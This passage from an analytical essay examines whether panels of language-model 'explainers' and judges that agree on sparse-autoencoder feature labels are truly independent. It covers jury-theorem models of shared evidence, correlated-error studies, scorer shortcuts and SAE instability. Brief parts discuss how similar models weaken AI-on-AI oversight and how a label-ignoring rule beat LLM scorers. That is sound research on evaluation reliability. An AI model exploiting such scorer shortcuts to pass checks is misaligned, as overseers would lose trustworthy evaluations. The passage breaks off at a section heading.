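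Which models are on the panel matters more than how many there are. The best panel of five was equivalent to 2.17 independent votes, almost as many as all nine judges together. Kim and colleagues used panels of three to label features in *DECODE*. Panels of that size averaged 1.69 independent votes, and the best reached 1.95. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the majority more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, by 1.3 percentage points, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than the average judge. Its errors were strongly correlated with those of Claude and GPT-4o, so the three tended to vote together when they were wrong.

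### How much the study supports

Some of the answers that Kohli counted as errors may be reasonable. If 45 people choose one label, 40 another and 15 the third, Kohli's measure counts a panel that unanimously chooses the second as wrong, even though 40 people agree with it. Such cases were common among the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong. On 22 of them, no label had the support of half the people, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. The 9.1% error rate on unanimous items therefore probably overstates how often the judges were all clearly wrong.

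However, the judges' errors are still correlated on clearer items. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, more than on the full set but still far from nine. On RewardBench, where correct answers are fixed and don't depend on a vote among 100 people, the panel was worth only 1.99 votes. People disagreed little on at least five of the items that every judge got wrong. The judges also tended to find contradictions where people did not, which accounted for about half of the 51 failures.

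Judges may also fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, even if the judges have no mistaken habit in common. To allow for this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average φ after shuffling was 0.060, compared with the actual 0.391, so difficulty for people explains little of the correlation. But a sentence pair can be easy for people and hard for language models, perhaps because of an unusual phrase, and the study doesn't measure that kind of difficulty separately. It is therefore unclear from the results how much of the correlation comes from shared habits of thought and how much from questions that are hard for language models.

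For someone relying on explainers' agreement, whether they fail for shared or separate reasons matters less than it may seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between the two main assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, that voters' errors are independent and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Once a researcher accounts for everything that makes a particular question misleading, the remaining errors may well be independent. But on a misleading question, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A feature that is hard for all language models to describe would be a question of this kind. The explainers could all fail, each for its own reasons, and a researcher who doesn't know which features are hard would not know when to distrust them.

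The panel was no better than its best member, but Kohli needed the answer key to know which judge was best, as the paper acknowledges. Without the key, a user could easily choose badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but on MNLI it was right on 68.3% of items, close to the judges' average of 67.5%. The panel was right on 72.0% of MNLI items, 4.5 percentage points above that average. Nobody has an answer key for features, so for a researcher who can't tell which explainer is best, it is fairer to compare a panel with a typical explainer, and the panel helped by that standard.

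Kohli's result is compatible with the success Verga and colleagues reported for panels of models from different families, because the two studies made different comparisons. As Kohli reads their work, Verga and colleagues compared the panel with an average single judge, and averaging several judges removes quirks that only one of them has. Kohli compared the panel with its best member and with an imaginary panel of independent judges. A nine-judge panel worth 2.2 independent votes can beat a typical judge and still fall far short of nine independent ones. Verga and colleagues' evidence supports using a second developer's model, but it doesn't justify multiplying the explainers' error rates together when they agree.

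Kohli's comparison with people is weaker evidence. Panels of ten human labels appeared to be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, which is far from full independence but about twice as many as the language models. This suggests that the problem is unusually severe for models. But Kohli didn't follow individual annotators from item to item. The calculation drew ten labels at random for each item from the pool of 100, which removed any habits that particular people carried from one item to the next. It therefore doesn't show how many votes a panel of ten actual people would be worth. The claim that human coders would be twice as independent depends on this comparison, but the models' own correlations don't.

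The study also covers only one panel of models, released in 2024 and 2025, many of which now have successors. The confidence interval for the main result, 2.07 to 2.31 votes, accounts for variation in the questions but not in the choice of judges. Kohli notes that future models may be less correlated. Repeating the measurement wouldn't take many questions, since the estimate stabilized after 200 to 300. For feature labels, though, it would be hard to find even that many features with known correct descriptions.

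The most important difference between the study and the safeguard is the task. Kohli's judges chose between two or three fixed answers, while an explainer writes a free description. With three options, two judges who are both wrong will match half the time even if they choose between the wrong answers at random. Explainers have many more ways to be wrong, so a panel with the same φ might produce far fewer matching wrong labels. The 9.1% error rate therefore can't simply be applied to feature labels, and Kohli warns that correlations may differ on open-ended tasks. Correlations could also be higher for explainers, because each of Kohli's judges saw the complete question, while an explainer sees only a few dozen of the passages on which a feature is active, and all the explainers on a panel normally see the same ones.

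## A second case against: all the explainers read the same evidence

Suppose three explainers have no habits in common, so when one misreads a set of passages, the others are no more likely than usual to misread it. They can still all be wrong about a feature, because they all read the same passages, and those passages may misrepresent the feature. Replacing one developer's model with another's doesn't remove this shared source of error.

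### Jurors in one courtroom

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's theorem tacitly assumes that a larger jury has more evidence. That would be true if each juror viewed the crime scene from a different position and found a separate clue. But jurors normally sit in one courtroom and hear the same witnesses, so a thousand of them have no more evidence than twelve do. Dietrich and List think the same is true of many expert panels.

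They draw the difference as a causal diagram. Let T be the truth, E the shared evidence and V₁ to Vₙ the votes, with an arrow from each cause to its effects:

Separate evidence: T → V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ

Shared evidence: T → E → V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ

Effects that don't influence each other are independent once all their common causes are fixed. If flu causes both a sore throat and a fever, and nothing else links the two symptoms, then among people with flu a sore throat doesn't make a fever more likely. Fixing T is enough to make the votes independent, as Condorcet assumed, when jurors see separate evidence, but when they share the same evidence, E must be fixed instead. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit will conclude that the shared evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too.

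Dietrich and List therefore distinguish the correct vote, which matches the truth, from the *ideal vote*, which an observer would cast after interpreting the evidence as well as anyone could. The two differ when the evidence is misleading, as when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. If each juror is more likely than not to cast the ideal vote, then as the jury grows, the majority becomes certain to cast it too. The probability that the majority is correct then approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

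This limit applies even when the jurors are strong readers of the evidence or vote unanimously. In most earlier models of dependent voters, such as those with opinion leaders, a large enough jury still became certain to be right if the correlation was not too high. In this model, a jury of any size can be wrong unless the evidence never misleads.

### A ceiling of 80%

Let c be the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and r the probability that a juror reads it as an ideal observer would. Let M be the probability, from Condorcet's formula, that most jurors read it that way. If the evidence is equally reliable whichever answer is true, Dietrich and List's result for a jury of odd size becomes

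P(majority right) = c × M + (1 − c) × (1 − M).

The second term covers cases where the evidence is misleading but most jurors misread it and so reach the right answer by accident. As the jury grows, M approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches c.

Suppose the examples shown to a panel of explainers would mislead an ideal reader one time in five, so c = 0.8, and each explainer reads them correctly with probability r = 0.7. Suppose also that there are two possible answers, equally likely at the outset. A single explainer is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The table compares panels of these explainers with panels of independent voters who are also right with probability 0.62.

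| Panel size | Majority right, shared evidence | Majority right, independent votes | Unanimous panel right, shared evidence | Unanimous panel right, independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

Sharing the evidence barely lowers the accuracy of a majority vote among three explainers, because at this level of skill most errors are misreadings, which voting removes. It matters much more to someone who relies on unanimous answers. When nine explainers that read the same examples agree, they are still wrong one time in five, whereas nine independent explainers that agree are almost certainly right.

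As explainers get better at reading the examples, a larger share of their remaining errors comes from the examples themselves. A second explainer then removes fewer errors, and accuracy nears its ceiling with fewer explainers. At r = 0.95, one explainer is right with probability 0.77 and a majority of three with probability just under 0.80, while three independent voters of the same individual accuracy would reach 0.87. The error correlation φ between two such explainers is 0.73, higher than for any pair of models in Kohli's study, even though their reading errors are independent by assumption.

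A low φ doesn't rule out the problem either. At r = 0.7, φ is only 0.11 because frequent misreadings hide the errors that come from the examples, but the ceiling is still 80%.

Having many possible wrong labels doesn't help when the examples themselves are misleading, because they lead every careful reader to the same wrong label. In the earlier calculation with ten possible wrong labels, two explainers who agreed were right 98% of the time, because independent mistakes seldom coincide. Suppose instead that each explainer has a 0.7 probability of writing the label that the examples best support, and that the examples are misleading one time in five. A label that two explainers agree on is then right about 79% of the time. If three explainers agree, the figure is 80%, compared with 99.9% in the earlier calculation.

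The 80% is an illustrative assumption. The true share is unknown and surely varies with the feature and with how the researcher picks the examples. The argument holds for any share above zero.

### Three correct readings of the apology feature

The feature that is active on apologies and, more weakly, on refusals is such a case. The three explainers saw the same ten customer-service apologies and correctly described them as customer-service apologies. An ideal reader given those examples would have written much the same label, and so would an explainer from a fourth developer.

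An ideal reader might suspect that the ten examples don't show the whole pattern and choose a broader label, but nothing in the examples favours "refusals" over, say, "polite formulas" or "complaints about deliveries". Explainers that broadened the label would probably disagree with one another, which would at least warn the researcher. But if they all chose "polite language in business correspondence", they would agree on a different wrong label.

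So it would be a mistake to call the explainers biased here. A researcher could find no correlation between their errors on tasks with known answers, and this failure could still occur, because the errors become correlated only when the explainers read the same unrepresentative passages.

### Other common causes

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, note that besides shared evidence, voters can all be affected by things that have nothing to do with the question, such as sunny weather that makes every juror more lenient. They show that votes are independent given the truth if no voter influences another and the truth is the only common cause of their votes. They regard this as a special situation of limited practical significance. Explainers on a panel meet the first condition when they write their labels separately, but they fail the second whenever they receive the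 same prompt or examples.

Dietrich and Spiekermann also prove a version of the jury theorem for voters who share such causes. It divides problems into easy ones, on which each voter is right with some probability p above one half, and hard ones, on which each is right with probability 1 − p. In one of their hard problems, a team of doctors relies on a pregnancy test that has given a rare false negative. As a group of voters grows, its probability of being right approaches the share of problems that are easy. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) has a parallel result for language models, in which the deceptiveness of the questions is the only limit on the accuracy of very large ensembles.

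The theorem still gives some reason to enlarge a panel. If more problems are easy than hard, the majority's accuracy rises with every pair of added voters, though not to 1. A companion paper, *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), sums up a related theorem as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

Dietrich and Spiekermann warn, however, that the improvement depends on the symmetry between p and 1 − p. Suppose 60% of features have fair examples, on which each explainer is right with probability 0.99. The other 40% have misleading examples, on which each is right with probability 0.4, perhaps through a lucky guess. One explainer is then right with probability 0.754, a majority of three with probability 0.741 and a majority of nine with probability 0.707. Majority voting adds almost nothing on the fair examples, because a single explainer is already nearly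 always right, and on the misleading ones the wrong explainers usually outvote those that guessed correctly.

### What a standard panel shares

Explainers on a panel that uses the usual software share at least five inputs: the examples, the prompt, the length of the passages, the scorer with its test data, and the dictionary of features. Each input can cause the same error in every explainer's label.

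The examples depend first on which text the researcher runs through the subject model. When Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma-2-9b on 10 million tokens of web text, in 256-token stretches, 15% of the 131,000 features in an SAE's dictionary were never active. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active. So the choice of text determines whether an explainer gets any examples of some features, and presumably which contexts are missing from the examples of others.

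The prompt determines what counts as an answer. The standard prompt is to describe what the passages that activate a feature have in common, but some features are easier to describe by their effect on what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-9b that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. Given the standard prompt, three explainers could all agree on a superficial theme in the passages.

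The passages are 32 tokens long, or about two dozen words. Paulo and colleagues expect this to be too short for features that depend on longer context, and they left those features for future work. For example, if a feature is active only on the second apology in an email, a passage that starts after the first apology looks to any reader like an example of apologising.

### The same test for every label

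A scorer might catch a label that all the explainers got wrong, but only if the test passages differ from the examples in a way that exposes the error. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical study of how unreliable problem-solvers can check one another, measures the value of a check as the rate at which it accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If a check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, passing it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four. A ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged. A test made of strong apology examples and random web text would accept "apologies in customer-service emails" about as often as the full label, so its ratio would be close to one.

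Using scorers from several developers doesn't change this if they are all given the same test. Chen found the middle-token shortcut in fuzzing tests run mostly with two scorers, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and the rule that ignores the label (0.979) beat both (0.864 and 0.812). The size of its lead depends on the marks that Chen rebuilt. With the marks in the inactive passages placed at random, the rule averaged 0.880 and beat the scorers on only about half of the runs. A second rule, which counts the marked tokens regardless of position, reached 0.969.

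Chen also found that some of the examples shown to the explainer reappear in the test. The current version of Paulo and colleagues' software picks both sets with the same random seed, so the explainer has already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature. A label that fits the explainer's examples and little else still gets credit for those 10.

These flaws affect how high the scores are, but may not affect which features score better than others. Chen compared one scorer's results on the stored passages with its results on passages cut at random places, and the two rankings of 49 features were similar (rank correlation 0.73). The study gives no reason to discard the published rankings, but a high score still does not independently confirm a label that a panel agrees on.

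### The same dictionary of features

Every explainer on the panel also assumes that the feature is worth naming. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether an SAE would find the same features if it were retrained. They kept the subject model, the training text and its order the same, and changed only the random starting values. An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case (1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular ones).

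For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, the two runs shared only 30% of their features. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, they shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

A feature that appears in only one run can still get a good label. One run produced a feature that the explainer described as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the label scored 0.865 in detection. The closest available partner in the other run was a feature for characters inside longer words, with a similarity of 0.10. A panel of explainers would probably have agreed about the Supreme Court feature, and their label might well have been right about when it is active. But their agreement would not have shown that the feature is a real unit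 of the model, since it did not appear in another run of the same procedure.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activity but doesn't list the features the model truly uses. The 30% overlap doesn't hold for every SAE, because overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. The Llama experiment used a newer type of SAE that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, and this type was less stable than SAEs trained with the penalty λ‖f‖₁. A feature found in only one run may still be real, because the other run may have missed it.

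A later paper, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traces part of the instability to a correctable cause. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal most harmed the model's predictions had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A few extremely large activations had made one direction dominate the data, and each run rebuilt that direction from different features. When the researchers handled that direction separately, the runs shared between 73% and 99.5% of their top 50 features in the affected models. Across whole dictionaries, however, the shared proportion stayed between 44% and 68%. The correction therefore avoids much of the problem only for researchers who label just the most important features rather than an entire dictionary.

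### Changing the evidence as well as the reader

A researcher could reply to this objection by giving each explainer different passages. A panel of three already needs three requests per feature, so giving each explainer its own set of 40 passages adds no requests. Rare features may not have 120 active passages in the sample, and for those the researcher would have to run the subject model over more text.

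Giving each explainer its own examples could make their agreement considerably more reliable. Suppose three explainers each read their examples correctly with probability 0.95, and the examples mislead one time in five. If the explainers share the same examples, a unanimous answer is right with probability 0.80. If each has its own examples and these mislead independently, that probability rises to 0.97, because agreement then tests the examples as well as the explainers' reading of them.

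Independent sets of examples have to differ in whatever made the first set misleading, which might be the source of the text, the length of the passages or the range of activation strengths. Three different sets of apology examples that strongly activate the feature would all leave out refusals, and the explainers would agree on the same incomplete label as before. A researcher doesn't know in advance which property of the examples matters for a particular feature, so varying several at once is safer than drawing more passages by the same rule.

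Separate examples also make disagreement harder to interpret. If explainers read the same passages, any difference in their labels must come from the explainers, but if they read different passages, it may also come from the passages. If one explainer writes "apologies" and another "refusals", both may have read their own examples correctly, in which case a majority vote would discard half of the right answer. The researcher can separate the two causes by having each explainer label the other's examples.

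The dictionary is harder to vary, because changing it requires training another SAE. A researcher who has two SAEs can check whether a feature appears in both before asking any explainer to label it. This check helps show whether the feature is more than an accident of training. Adding explainers can't show that if they all read examples from the same SAE.

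## Why models of different developers converge, and whether they converge on the truth

Giving each explainer its own passages doesn't change how it tends to interpret them. Kohli found that errors are nearly as correlated between models from different developers as between models from the same developer. But this correlation, φ, doesn't distinguish between two models making the same mistake and making different ones. The *coincidence of wrong answers* does, because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

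### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built the *DECODE* panel, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. A leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The average there was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. All of the Hugging Face pairs and 97.5% of the Helm pairs were above chance.

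Some pairs of models were almost identical. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim, Garg and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. A researcher who put both on a panel would, in effect, be using the same model twice.

To find out which pairs coincide most, they fitted a regression, which estimates each characteristic's contribution while holding the others fixed. The table shows the expected coincidence for an average pair and how many percentage points each characteristic adds.

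| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, nothing shared | 40% | 60% |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

More accurate models are more likely to make the same mistakes, even when they share neither a company nor an architecture. On Helm, when two accurate models from different companies are both wrong, they should give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, compared with about 62% for two models of average accuracy from the same company. On Hugging Face, sharing a company and an architecture raises the rate more than going from average to high accuracy does.

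The Hugging Face result is harder to apply to a panel of explainers, because individuals made many of its 349 models by adapting a large developer's model. Two models listed under different "companies" may have started from the same weights. Some of the apparent effect of architecture probably reflects this shared starting point. Helm concentrates on larger companies, so its pairs of models are more like the panels a researcher would assemble.

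In a third test, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings themselves and counted any difference from their own rating as a model's error. The errors of two models from different companies correlated at about 0.65 on average, and sharing a company made no significant difference. The true correlation is probably lower, because both models' errors are measured against the same human rating, so an eccentric human rating appears as an error in both.

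### Allowing for accuracy

The coincidence of wrong answers leaves out how often two models are wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two in a measure they call CAPA. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that two models give to option o. Their observed agreement is

c_obs = the average over all questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o), summed over the options.

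The agreement expected from independent models depends on the average probability each gives to the correct option, a₁ and a₂. If every question has m options,

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. The earlier pair of models were each wrong on 30 of 100 questions and both wrong on 17, so both were right on 57. If each question has four options, their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. φ is 0.38 whether or not their wrong answers match, but CAPA changes. If the wrong answers never match, observed agreement is 0.57 and CAPA is 0.10. If they match on 60% of the 17 shared failures, CAPA is 0.32.

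Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. CAPA rose with accuracy on both question sets and within individual subjects. The researchers warn that this could undermine juries of language models. One weakness of this evidence is that the formula for c_exp assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so a question with one especially tempting wrong option raises CAPA even if the models have nothing else in common.

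### Free text

Explainers write descriptions, so studies of open-ended writing are closer to their task than multiple-choice studies are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and reports detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times. Software converted every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When two different models answered the same request, their answers had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o reached 0.81, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared whole phrases.

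That comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because two answers to the same request share a topic, and usually a length and tone, even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers expressing different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, near the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues reported between models. Pairs in the original study did exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But those original pairs were repeated answers from the same model, so the difference is stronger evidence that individual models repeat themselves than that different models give similar answers.

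Sorting answers by their content gives clearer evidence of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer to "Write a metaphor about time" compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the original study, it appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 answers that 43 open models gave to a nearly identical request. Explainers that converged in this way would write matching labels. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may reflect a human preference. Neither study can settle this, because Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues set aside a small pilot collection of human answers after suspecting that language models had written most of them.

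According to Kim, Garg and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. This counts against treating three explainers like three human coders. It doesn't show that explainers would make the same mistakes, because creative tasks have no wrong answers.

### Whether newer models are still converging

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They matched each model with models that other developers released at about the same time. When the models listed unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between their answers (1 minus the similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The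 distance also fell in all 1,000 random selections of one model per family.

Other measures suggest that models are becoming less alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed five families of small open models from 2024 to 2026 with 25 measures of similarity. The embedding distance between families fell by 10%, much as Patel's group found, but the distance rose by 9.6% when answers were matched sentence by sentence. Of the 21 measures that changed significantly, 14 showed the families moving apart. The sentence-level measure also tracked people's judgments of meaning better than embeddings did, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.42.

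The largest of these divergences were in how models open and close their answers, which matters little for a label. The gap between embeddings and sentences matters more, because newer explainers might agree that a feature concerns apologies but increasingly differ about which apologies. Software that compares labels by embedding could count such labels as agreeing.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) gives little support for claims that convergence has reversed or that it will continue. It asked 105 models for one-word answers in categories such as a language or a dance. Within the six major developers' model lines, newer models gave more conventional answers (rank correlation −0.27). The correlation weakened to −0.12 and was no longer significant when small models were compared only with small ones and flagships only with flagships.

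### What makes the models alike

Developers of commercial models keep most of their training data secret, so several of the proposed causes are inferences. The most obvious proposed cause is that every developer trains on web text and would pick up the same errors from it. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found 172 yes-or-no questions about the world's scripts that four models all got wrong. A sparse or slanted written record could have caused these errors, but the errors alone don't prove that it did.

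Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, come closer to an experiment. They took the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and trained it on about a thousand sample answers. Thirty of these showed how to write a metaphor, but none of the thirty covered the five topics they later tested. The model still favoured a particular comparison for four of the five. When they added an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt it, and 48 of its 100 metaphors for time used a river. By contrast, adding a single example of a comparison the model already favoured raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic.

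The preference must therefore predate the instruction training, which suggests it came from the original training text. Fortier and colleagues add that a comparison's frequency in that text doesn't by itself predict whether it becomes the favourite. They also tested only one model. Models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI favour the river too, so the preference probably has a common source in human writing, though their agreement doesn't identify that source.

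Models can also learn from each other's output. This is documented in feature labelling, where He and colleagues trained their Gemma and Llama explainers to imitate labels by GPT-4o mini. For general-purpose models it remains a conjecture. Jiang and colleagues suggest synthetic text as a possible cause of convergence, and Patel and colleagues say they can't account for *distillation*, the training of one model on another's answers. Text Unicorn and Palmyra probably have some such link, because they give the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both get wrong, and training on the same websites would hardly produce that much agreement by itself.

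The evidence on later training, or *post-training*, is more direct, and it shows that post-training can increase or reduce convergence. Qiu and colleagues compared successive stages of two models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which started from different base models. The embedding distance between them was 0.252 after training on sample answers, 0.172 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.164 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so the result shows how similar post-training affects different base models, but it is weaker evidence about competitors who keep their methods apart. Goel and colleagues likewise found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity in models trained to follow instructions. But post-training can also make a model less conventional. In *The One-Word Census*, one release of DeepSeek-V3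 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories, while a later release did so in only 7. The paper attributes the difference to post-training.

Common benchmarks are the least documented cause of convergence. Developers may tune their models to the same public tests, and test questions may leak into training text, but leaked answers would mostly make models agree on correct answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) partly tests this explanation. The forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, and 0.78 without the questions suspected of leaking, so leaks don't explain the correlation. It doesn't necessarily come from shared bias either, because all sensible forecasters err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

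Architecture seems to matter less than the safeguard implies. Goel and colleagues looked at models that use Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. They tentatively concluded that using such alternatives may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

### Convergence on the same world

Models might also grow alike because they are all getting closer to the truth, just as two good maps of a city resemble each other because they show the same streets. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar idea about the internal activity of neural networks, called the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge towards a shared statistical representation of the underlying world, even when they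 differ in architecture, training data, or whether they process text or images.

Researchers test for convergence by giving two models the same inputs and comparing the resulting activations. A *local* measure lists each input's nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. For example, both models might place an apology for a late parcel next to an apology for a cancelled train. A *global* measure compares the overall arrangement of all the inputs.

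Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these scores can rise simply because networks get larger. They corrected for this by estimating how much similarity would appear if the inputs were matched at random. After the correction, global convergence largely disappeared, but models still agreed on which inputs were neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove the global trend when researchers apply it to the highest score across many layers. They consider global convergence an open question; the evidence that models agree on neighbours is stronger.

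*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since models may only be learning the same statistical patterns in their observations. Language models mostly observe text that people wrote. A misconception that many people repeat is also a pattern in that text, so models could converge on it as they do on facts.

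Some convergence is clearly towards the truth. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared models from OpenAI and Google on measures that researchers extract from transcripts. One measure requires dividing a count by the transcript's length, and newer models agreed more on it because they computed the ratio more accurately. Older models had put the length at anywhere from a tenth to three times the true figure. Even so, the correlation between the two newest models was only 0.61.

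### Tempting answers and faulty keys

Getting closer to the truth could explain only indirectly why models agree on wrong answers. On a question with nine wrong options, a weak model may choose any of them, while a strong one rules out the absurd ones and, when it errs, picks the most plausible of those left. Two strong models would then make the same mistakes even if they had learned from entirely different texts. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are "closer" to correct.

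This effect could be large. If one wrong option attracted about three quarters of the errors on every Helm question, and models otherwise erred independently, their wrong answers would coincide 60% of the time, which is the average observed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper attributes this partly to attractive wrong options. A majority of its 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

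Tempting answer options can't fully explain why models make the same errors. All models see the same options, so the options can't account for why errors coincide more among models from one company. Errors also correlate when there are no options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities and found that the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. Thirty models with that correlation would be worth about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models.

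A stricter test would compare how often two models give the same wrong answer to a question with how often wrong answers to that question usually match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates this baseline from the other models in its sample, which can reveal pairs that are unusually alike. But if all the models share a misconception, the baseline includes it and the comparison won't reveal it. Wrong answers from people would make a better baseline for detecting errors peculiar to language models.

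Faulty answer keys may also cause correct answers to be counted as errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and models err independently, with their errors spread evenly over the wrong options. Two weak models that know 60% of the answers will appear to give the same wrong answer on 36% of the questions they both fail, close to the 33% expected by chance. For two strong models that know 95%, the figure is 89%, because most of their apparent shared errors are questions they both got right. Agreement therefore rises steeply with accuracy, as it does in the leaderboard data, even though the models' errors are independent in both cases.

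Nobody has established how much of the leaderboard result comes from faulty answer keys. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared confident errors on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong. The paper lists flawed questions as one explanation, alongside shared misconceptions and biases from training, but the sample is too small to tell these apart. Another artefact, a preference for certain answer letters, seems less important. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that this preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models after accounting for overall skill, but the pattern depended on one very small model.

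The fact that coincidence rises with accuracy is therefore weak evidence that better models share more biases. The evidence that models share many errors is stronger because it also comes from tasks without answer options.

Even if models converge on the truth about the world, their feature labels could still be wrong, because a feature need not match any category people use. Explainers that share an accurate picture of the world would all recognise "apologies" as a natural category, which could lead them all to leave out the refusals.

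## What has been measured on feature labels themselves

Most of the evidence that models from different developers share errors comes from quizzes, judging tasks and creative prompts, and it may not carry over to feature labels. A quiz mainly tests what a model has learned, whereas an explainer has to infer a pattern from a handful of passages. A shared misconception about chemistry would rarely affect that inference, but a shared tendency to name the topic of the passages and overlook a prefix often would. A quiz might never reveal that tendency.

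Four studies from 2026 compare explainers from different developers on real features. All four score the labels, and some also measure how similar the explainers' labels are. None has a list of correct labels, so none can count how often two explainers both mislabel the same feature.

### Changing the explainer and changing the passages

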